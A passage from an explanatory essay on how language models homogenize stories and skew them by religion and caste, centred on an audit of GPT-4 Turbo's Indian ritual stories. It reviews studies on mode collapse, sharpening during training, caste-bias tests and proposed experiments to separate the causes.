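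Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for Norway, the United States, Israel and Palestine and sampled many other countries. They found that after about ten stories per country, further reading added little. They didn't count how many of the 11,800 stories follow the outline, so they give no percentage to compare with another model's.

They also ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. A request for a "Norwegian story" might well invite a story about heritage, and a festival is an easy way to include heritage. This objection applies less to Bhatt and colleagues' prompts because they specify a topic. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence of templated localization than either is alone, although both used models that are now old.

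Researchers can also compare stories by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers. Rathore (2026) did this in *Which India Survives Translation?* with 54 short texts by Claude Sonnet and Gemini in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the texts were closer to authentic works from their own tradition than to those from the other two. But their similarity across traditions was 0.52 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 means identical, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenization.

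That range is hard to interpret because the study doesn't measure how similar authentic works from different traditions are to one another. Labels also affect embeddings. As Rathore points out, names such as Pabuji and Marwar appear in both the prompts and the authentic texts, so a story could score well by repeating them.

### Comparing plots with stories by people

When stories share a plot, the cause may be the task rather than the model. Wedding stories tend to end with a wedding, whoever writes them. Stories that people write for the same prompts show how much variety the task allows.

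Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write short fiction, with two popular human stories for each. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write two stories per prompt. They grouped the stories into triplets, each with a reference story and two candidates for the same prompt. They asked annotators which candidate was closer to the reference in theme, events and outcome, and told them to ignore names, setting and style.

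Two people judged each of 100 triplets and agreed on 86 percent of them. For the full comparison of 53,240 triplets, GPT-5 summarized each story's theme, events and outcome, and a program compared embeddings of the summaries. The results of this method matched the human judgments 82 percent of the time.

The main result is the selection rate, which is how often a candidate story from the same source as the reference story was judged closer to it than a candidate from another source. The rate was 80 to 90 percent for most models. It was 73.9 percent for Kimi K2.5, and the lowest rate among the models was 62.6 percent, for an early training stage of the small OLMo model. For human stories the rate was 30.8 percent, so a person's story was usually judged closer to a model's story than to another person's.

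A number line helps explain how a rate can fall below 50 percent. If two human stories are at −10 and 10 and a model's story is at 0, each human story is 20 away from the other but only 10 from the model's. Model stories can therefore be close to human stories without varying as much. Thennal D K and Hatzel describe leading models' stories in roughly this way, as converging on a "mean" narrative.

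The rates also depend on which other stories are in the comparison. With GPT-5 as the judge, and counting only its most confident answers, the human rate was 6.8 percent against leading models but 50 percent against the small OLMo models. So 30.8 percent isn't a general measure of human variety. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because two human stories usually have different authors while two stories from a model share one. But even stories from different models were much closer to one another than to human stories. When the reference came from a model and one candidate was a human story, the human story was judged closer to the reference only 9 to 17 percent of the time.

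Thennal D K and Hatzel also tried a stronger version of the audit's explicit prompt. Models in a group took turns writing stories, and each was given all the group's earlier stories and asked to make the next one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less similar, but they mostly remained more similar to each other than to stories by other models. Human stories still matched the models' stories poorly, so the models' stories had not spread across the range that human stories cover. Raising the temperature had little effect except on the early stage of OLMo.

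The history experiment used a small, fast judging model that matched people's judgments on 77 percent of triplets, but on only 64 percent of triplets whose stories came from three different models. The judging model is good enough to show that asking for a different story didn't produce human-like variety, but not to measure a modest improvement precisely.

### Why earlier answers seem to help in one study and not in another

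These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model shown its earlier answers gives answers nearly as varied as people's, but the two studies measure variety differently. Zhang and colleagues counted answers that differ in a way a user would care about, and many of their requests, such as dice rolls and recommendations, have short answers. If a model has already recommended one book, recommending a different one provides all the variety the task needs.

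Eight wedding stories might have different families, villages and ceremonies, but in each one a grandmother persuades the parents to accept the match. A user could reasonably count these as eight different answers, while an annotator following the instructions of Thennal D K and Hatzel would find them nearly the same. Showing a model its earlier stories could therefore increase the variety a user would count to a human level and hardly affect the plots.

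The human comparisons differ too, since the people in Zhang and colleagues' study all came from one institution, while the Reddit stories came from many unconnected writers. The models were also different, so the conflict may come partly from the models rather than the measures. Running both measures on the same stories would show whether the measures themselves disagree.

We still don't know whether the audit's history prompts changed the plots. The later wedding stories about disapproving families suggest some change, but perhaps only from one stock plot to another.

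### Which measures to report together

Researchers repeating the audit could code each story's plot as well as its religion and caste. For a wedding story, they could capture most of the plot by recording what problem the characters face, who solves it, and how the story ends. They could then calculate an effective number of plots with the same formula used for groups.

They should calculate it within each group as well as for the whole set. The table shows three imaginary sets, each with 50 General and 50 SC weddings.

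| Set | General weddings | SC weddings | Plots overall | Plots within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All reconciliation | All reconciliation | 1 | 1 |
| B | All grand celebration | All forbidden love | 2 | 1 |
| C | Half celebration, half forbidden love | Half celebration, half forbidden love | 2 | 2 |

All three sets have the same mix of castes. Set A reuses one template and changes only the labels. Set B has more plots, but it confines Dalit couples to stories about prejudice, which is arguably worse. Set C has no more plots than B but gives both groups the same range. A measure that rewards any difference between groups would score B highest, so greater difference isn't always an improvement.

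 A useful report would combine a few measures that fail in different ways:

- The groups' shares and their effective number, which show who appears.
- The rate of mixed marriages, compared with the rate after shuffling the brides among the grooms. This shows whether caste affects whom the characters marry.
- The similarity of the stories before and after masking names, castes and ceremonies, both within and between groups. This detects reused phrasing.
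- The effective number of plots, overall and within each group.
- Triplet judgments that include human stories, which show whether the plots are more alike than the task requires.

Log-odds and core-periphery analysis are more useful for deciding what to read closely than for measuring variety, because neither gives a number that is easy to compare across studies.

Collecting the human stories would take the most work. Researchers could ask writers from each state, including writers from minority communities, to write 500-word stories from the audit's prompts. Judging them would be cheaper. Thennal D K and Hatzel paid annotators $1.30 per triplet. At that rate, two judgments on each of 100 triplets would cost about $260, though stories of this length might cost twice as much.

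## What the results can show about the source of the bias

Seth and colleagues rejected prompts for a story with "another religion" or "another caste" because they wanted to study GPT-4 Turbo's "inherent representational bias." They didn't define "inherent," and it could mean several things, each of which needs its own test.

| Possible meaning | What would test it | Result for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
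| A stable default: the model usually writes about the same groups | Independent requests with an unmarked prompt | Present for both religion and caste |
| A persistent default: the skew survives requests for variety | History prompts | Present for religion in three states, mixed for caste |
| Missing knowledge about a group | Direct requests, such as for a Muslim wedding, and factual questions | Seth and colleagues write that direct requests work but give no counts |
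| A skew that training adds to the one already in the text | Comparing the stories with the training text, and the model with its own earlier versions | Unknown, since OpenAI has released neither |

A model that accurately reproduced skewed training text would have a stable default even if the training process added nothing to the skew. Knowing the default and its persistence is enough to predict the stories. A developer who wants to change them also needs to know the source of the skew, because more text about Muslims would help if the training text is skewed but might do little if the training process adds the skew.

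### What a request for variety can't reveal

A model that keeps writing about Hindu weddings when asked for a different story may still have learned about other kinds. A new village or a new quarrel between the parents also makes a story different, so the model can meet the request without using anything it has learned about other religions.

A model can describe a distribution correctly and still produce answers that are very far from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30 percent.

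The prompt had contained those numbers, but a harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys without giving the results. When GPT-4o directly estimated how the public had answered, its estimates were off by an average total variation distance of 22 points. When it answered as 100 imaginary respondents, one at a time, the distance was 46 points. A researcher could similarly ask a model what share of weddings in Uttar Pradesh are Muslim. If it estimated about 19 percent but never wrote a story about a Muslim wedding, that couldn't be because it didn't know the makeup of the population, though it might still not know the customs.

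Asking in a different way can also bring out variety that repeatedly asking for another response does not. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to get 30 responses to the same creative prompt from models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The method it proposes, verbalized sampling, asks for five responses at once with a probability for each. The table shows average diversity scores, where 0 means that all responses have the same meaning and 100 is the maximum.

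| Task | Independent requests | "Tell another" in one conversation | Five at once with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 62.5 |

Asking for another joke nearly doubled the score, but asking for another story, which is close to the audit's implicit prompt, added less than 4 points. The last column shows that the models could still write more varied stories. The scores come from embeddings and don't show who the characters were, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with ritual stories and count the religions.

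Varied stories on request are equally poor evidence that the default is unbiased. Someone who asks for only one story still gets the default, however well the model responds to a second request. The new stories may also just be the model's second choice. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent. The audit's death stories from Odisha similarly switched from mostly Hindu to almost entirely "Other."

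### The winner-takes-all argument

Seth and colleagues' winner-takes-all conjecture concerns the last meaning in the first table, a skew that training adds. It assumes that the training text included plenty about Indian Muslims, and infers that the model must have exaggerated the lead of Hindus. This kind of exaggeration, called sharpening, gives common options a larger share of the output than they had in the training data and rare options a smaller one.

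A simple way to model sharpening is to raise each group's share of the text, *p*ᵢ, to a power γ and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^γ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^γ

Suppose 80 percent of the relevant text is about Hindus, 14 percent about Muslims and 6 percent about other groups. Squaring the shares gives 0.64, 0.0196 and 0.0036, which add up to 0.6632. The Hindu share of the stories is then 0.64 / 0.6632, or 96.5 percent.

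| γ | Hindu (%) | Muslim (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 80 | 14 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 91.4 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Moderate sharpening can therefore turn a clear majority into nearly all of the stories. Seth and colleagues also suggest that a marginal advantage would be enough, but this is a much stronger claim, because turning a lead of 51 to 49 percent into 95 percent of the stories would take a γ of about 74. The audit's results don't require such strong sharpening, since Hindus are a large majority in all four states and probably in the text about them too.

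The bigger problem is that a model with no sharpening at all would produce the same stories if its training text were 96.5 percent Hindu. Counting stories can't distinguish between the two explanations without an estimate of the share of Hindu text in the training data, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good information about GPT-4 Turbo's training data.

That estimate would also have to measure the share of Muslims in writing that resembles an answer to the prompt, such as English descriptions of the rituals of Rajasthan. A biography of a Mughal emperor adds to the text about Indian Muslims but hardly makes a Muslim wedding story more likely. Their share of the relevant writing could be tiny even if Wikipedia covers Indian Muslims well. So plenty of text about Muslims is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo has information about them, but weak evidence of sharpening.

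If the relevant text matched the population, the sharpening would have to be strong. Muslims are 19 percent of Uttar Pradesh's people, but at most two of the state's 300 baseline stories coded for religion are about them. Going from 19 percent to less than 1 percent would require a γ of about 3.5.

Seth and colleagues attribute the effect to "likelihood maximization," which could mean either choosing the most likely words while writing or a sharpening of the probabilities the model learned. The audit used a temperature of 1, which rules out the first, so any sharpening must already be in the learned probabilities.

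The other is the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Pretraining does maximize likelihood, but likelihood is highest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text. If the text has shares *p*ᵢ and the model gives them probabilities *s*ᵢ, the average loss, which training tries to minimize, is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ. With shares of 80, 14 and 6 percent, the loss is 0.62 when the model matches them and 0.83 when it squares and rescales them. Pretraining therefore pushes a model away from winner-takes-all behavior, though not perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes thousands of small GPT models trained on an artificial language, so that the correct distribution was known exactly.

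 In that 2026 paper, some of the models came out less varied than the language, and others came out more varied.

The conjecture has more difficulty explaining the results for caste. Seth and colleagues describe General castes as part of the "social majority," but these castes average only 17 percent of the population in the four states, where OBC families are the largest group. Raising shares to a power never changes their order, so sharpening the population shares would produce mostly OBC stories. It seems likely that the training text already favors General castes, given who has historically had access to education and publishing.

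But the order of the groups can change if the model sharpens the shares of individual castes instead. Suppose Brahmins have 30 percent of the text and 35 OBC castes have 2 percent each, for an OBC total of 70 percent. Squaring these shares gives 900 for Brahmins and 35 × 4 = 140 for the OBC castes together, so Brahmins get 87 percent of the stories. A large group made up of many small communities can therefore get fewer stories than a smaller group with one familiar caste. The baseline death stories fit this to some extent, since Rajputs were typical of Rajasthan and Brahmins of Uttar Pradesh. Still, other groups got 39 percent of the baseline caste stories on average.

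Sharpening would also limit the benefit of more diverse training data. With a γ of 2 and the "Other" share fixed at 6 percent, text that matched the population would give Muslims only 3 percent of the stories. More data would help in this example, but Muslims would need about 27 percent of the text to get 14 percent of the stories, which is their share of the population.

### How post-training can narrow the stories

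After pretraining, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions and gives helpful answers. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that raters prefer, and some models also get reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

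Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace much of the loss of variety to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. *Verbalized Sampling* represents this by splitting the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into its real merit and a bonus for typicality (plus noise, left out here):

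*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*true(*x*, *y*) + α ln πref(*y* | *x*)

Here πref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Preference training tries to increase the reward without moving too far from the base model, and a coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution is

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ πref(*y* | *x*)^γ · exp(*r*true(*x*, *y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

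If two stories have equal merit, only the first factor distinguishes them. The trained model then raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, as in the earlier example with religions. The squaring in that example corresponds to α = β.

To check whether raters have this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B's base model and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5's.

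This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't give a value of γ for wedding stories. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and the β for GPT-4 Turbo isn't public. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so part of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for clearer writing.

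Comparing base models with their tuned versions is a more direct test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison for 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each version answered prompts from 15 sets of tasks, 16 times per prompt. The table shows how much each stage of tuning changed the diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

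| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference training began, so raters' tastes can't be the only cause. Its example answers came from two other models, which probably gave it a narrow range to imitate, and those models may have had sharpened distributions themselves. Instruct learned from a broader set of sources and lost more at the preference stage. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage at which diversity is lost seems to depend on the data as well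 as the method.

For story prompts, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 6.9 effectively different stories, and 16 from either Think or Instruct to about 2.6. The Think version's vocabulary nevertheless became more varied, as one would expect if the model changed the names and details but kept telling the same story. A language-model judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in over 97 percent of comparisons, so developers can't simply go back to the base model. Some of the base model's variety may also have been incoherence.

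Jang and colleagues found a similar progression with simple choices, such as a fair coin flip. For the older OLMo 2, the distance from the requested distribution grew from 24 points in the base model to 32 after supervised fine-tuning, 41 after preference training and 44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of additional pretraining tokens, was off by 17 points, compared with 20 for its base model and 54 for the version tuned to follow instructions. Even the base models were poor at some tasks, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

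These studies make post-training a plausible cause of the audit's results, but neither measured religion or caste. A model's plots could become much less varied while its mix of religions stayed the same. Its stories could also become concentrated on a minority group, if the base model's most typical story was about that group.

### Caste in other tests and newer models

More than a year after the audit came out, no one appears to have published a study that uses its repeated-story method on another model. Other researchers have found caste bias with different methods, and their results vary in how much they show about default portrayals.

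*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from five studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first study, Zaveri and Shah asked the models for 50 hypothetical names of people in each of 128 groups of occupations. A program then assigned each surname to the social group most common among people with that surname, based on about 140 million Indian names. Zaveri and Shah also repeated the request for each of 641 districts.

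| Group | Share of workers (%) | Names with no place given (%) | Names by district, GPT-3.5 (%) | Names by district, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 17.9 | At most 4 | 10.3 | 12.6 |
| ST | 15.8 | At most 1 | 8.6 | 11.3 |

The "at most" figures are the highest for any of nine broad classes of occupation. Naming a district raised both shares considerably, but the models gave nearly the same mix for every district, while the real shares vary widely. Explicitly asking for names from all the caste groups also produced more SC and ST names, especially for jobs that require little education. As in the audit, changing the prompt could change who appeared without making the portrayal accurate.

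The coding method probably exaggerates the shortage. If 30 percent of the people with some surname are SC and the rest are neither SC nor ST, the program counts everyone with that surname as neither. Even a representative list of names would therefore appear to have too few SC names. The increase from naming a district is more reliable, because the same coding applies to both sets of names.

The other studies asked the models to make judgments about people. When given a name and asked to invent a job, GPT-3.5 gave 98 percent of people with ST surnames jobs in the two lower education categories, and gave 74 percent of those with surnames from outside the SC and ST groups jobs in the higher ones. GPT-4 showed less of this bias. In a hiring test, the models chose three of twelve résumés, four from each of the three groups, and shortlisted marginalized candidates 16 percent of the time. That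 is low whether it refers to a candidate's chance of selection or to the two groups' share of the places, which would be 25 percent and 67 percent in a fair draw.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 favored castes such as Brahmins when filling gaps in sentences. But in one of these sentences, the gap stands for the group that "constituted the nobility in India" through physical power, and the expected answer is the Kshatriyas. A model that gives this answer may only be repeating what history books contain.

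Stereotypes are easier to test this way than default portrayals. Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, in *DECASTE*, gave nine models a shuffled list of words, such as "scientist" and "manual scavenger," and two Indian names whose surnames suggest different castes. The model had to assign every word to one of the names. The score is

bias = 2 × (stereotyped assignments / all assignments) − 1

so 0 means no tendency and 1 means that every assignment followed the stereotype. When one name came from a dominant caste and the other from an oppressed one, GPT-4o scored 0.72, which means that 86 percent of its assignments were stereotyped. It scored 0.74 on a second task, in which it invented two people from named castes and decided who should do which job. Between two dominant castes, the scores were only 0.36 and 0.42. The models had to divide the words between two people, so the test shows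 which associations they had learned but not how often they would bring up either caste unasked.

GPT-5 had similar associations. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta*, an Italian news report, describes tests by MIT Technology Review and Harvard in which the model chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time across 105 sentences. In an example from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit."

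The same article describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma. When asked to polish a short biography of "a Dalit researcher," Gemini removed the word "Dalit," which is a very direct form of erasure. However, the article gives examples instead of counts, and Claude kept the word in one case and deleted it in another.

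*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the matchmaking audit mentioned earlier, also covers newer models, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Across 5,000 versions of 200 profiles, the researchers found a penalty for Dalit candidates on top of the preference for same-caste matches. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also rated Dalits lower. However, the researchers asked for ratings from the point of view of a possible spouse from "a traditional family," so the lower ratings could reflect the models' predictions of how a conservative family would react.

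*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that newer models still settle on one answer when many would do. It covers models including Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Qwen 3.6, and reports that nearly all of them settled on a single choice for several questions about social identity. Together with the caste tests, this makes it likely that current models have skewed default portrayals too. These findings don't establish how large the skew is in the models' ritual stories or whether it persists when they are asked for another story.

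### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most informative experiment would use a model whose training text is public. Olmo 3 is a good choice, because its developers released the data as well as the versions from each stage of training. For weddings in Rajasthan, the experiment could go like this:

1. Search the pretraining text for passages about weddings in Rajasthan, using Muslim terms such as *nikah* as well as Hindu ones. Code the religion in a random sample of 400 passages.
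2. Collect 400 stories from the base model at a temperature of 1. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so the prompt should look like the opening of a document, such as a title and a first line.
3. Give the tuned versions the same opening at the same temperature. Then repeat the request in the usual chat format, since the format itself may reduce diversity.
4. Code all the stories by the same rules as the passages.

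The temperature has to be the same because lowering it also sharpens the probability distribution. At each token, a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities. The table shows how a researcher could interpret some possible results.

| Hindu share of passages | Base model's stories | Tuned model's stories | Likely source of the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 97 | The text, which the model reproduces faithfully |
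| 80 | 97 | 97 | Pretraining, or a prompt that calls up only some of the text |
| 80 | 80 | 97 | Post-training |
| 97 | 97 | 80 | The text, with post-training reducing the skew |

With 400 passages, the margin of error for a group with a 14 percent share is about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish these cases. Deciding which passages are relevant is harder. A long wedding story probably affects how a model writes wedding stories more than a passing mention does, so the researcher should also report each group's share among stories alone.

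If post-training looks responsible, a method from Jang and colleagues could confirm it. They subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the tuned model's, then added different amounts of the difference back to the base model. For OLMo 2 with supervised fine-tuning, the distance from the requested distributions was 24 points with none of the difference added, 32 with all of it, and 41 with 1.25 times the difference. The same method could test whether the Hindu share of wedding stories rises as more of the difference is added.

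Direct requests can test for missing knowledge, and they work on closed models too. A researcher could ask for 100 stories about Muslim weddings in Rajasthan and 100 about Hindu ones, and have readers from both communities count the errors, as the annotators for TALES did. Factual questions would also help, such as the set about Indian culture described in OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, which has marking criteria written by experts. If a model made about as many errors for both kinds of wedding, missing knowledge probably wouldn't explain the absence of one of them. More errors about Muslim weddings wouldn't prove that missing knowledge was the reason, because the invented castes in the audit show that GPT-4 Turbo could write about communities it knew nothing about.

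Repeating the unmarked prompt in several languages would show how much the default depends on English. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that varying the language in which a model reasons broadened the cultural knowledge and values in its answers. Hindi and Urdu would make a useful pair, since they are very similar in everyday speech but have different scripts and religious associations. If a model wrote about Hindu weddings in Hindi and Muslim ones in Urdu, that would show it can write about both. But it might be inferring the family's religion from the language, so a balanced total across the two languages wouldn't mean that either default was balanced.

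The composed histories described earlier, in which the researcher chooses the mix of groups, would help explain why the stories in the audit stayed mostly Hindu. The model may have a strong preference for Hindu stories, or it may have been imitating the ones in its list. A researcher could test this by comparing the original list with a copy that has the same plots but Muslim names and ceremonies. If nearly all the new stories were Hindu with both lists, the preference must be strong enough to override the examples. If the altered list led to mostly Muslim stories, imitation would be the better explanation, and a single story about a Muslim wedding early in a conversation might be enough to change later ones.
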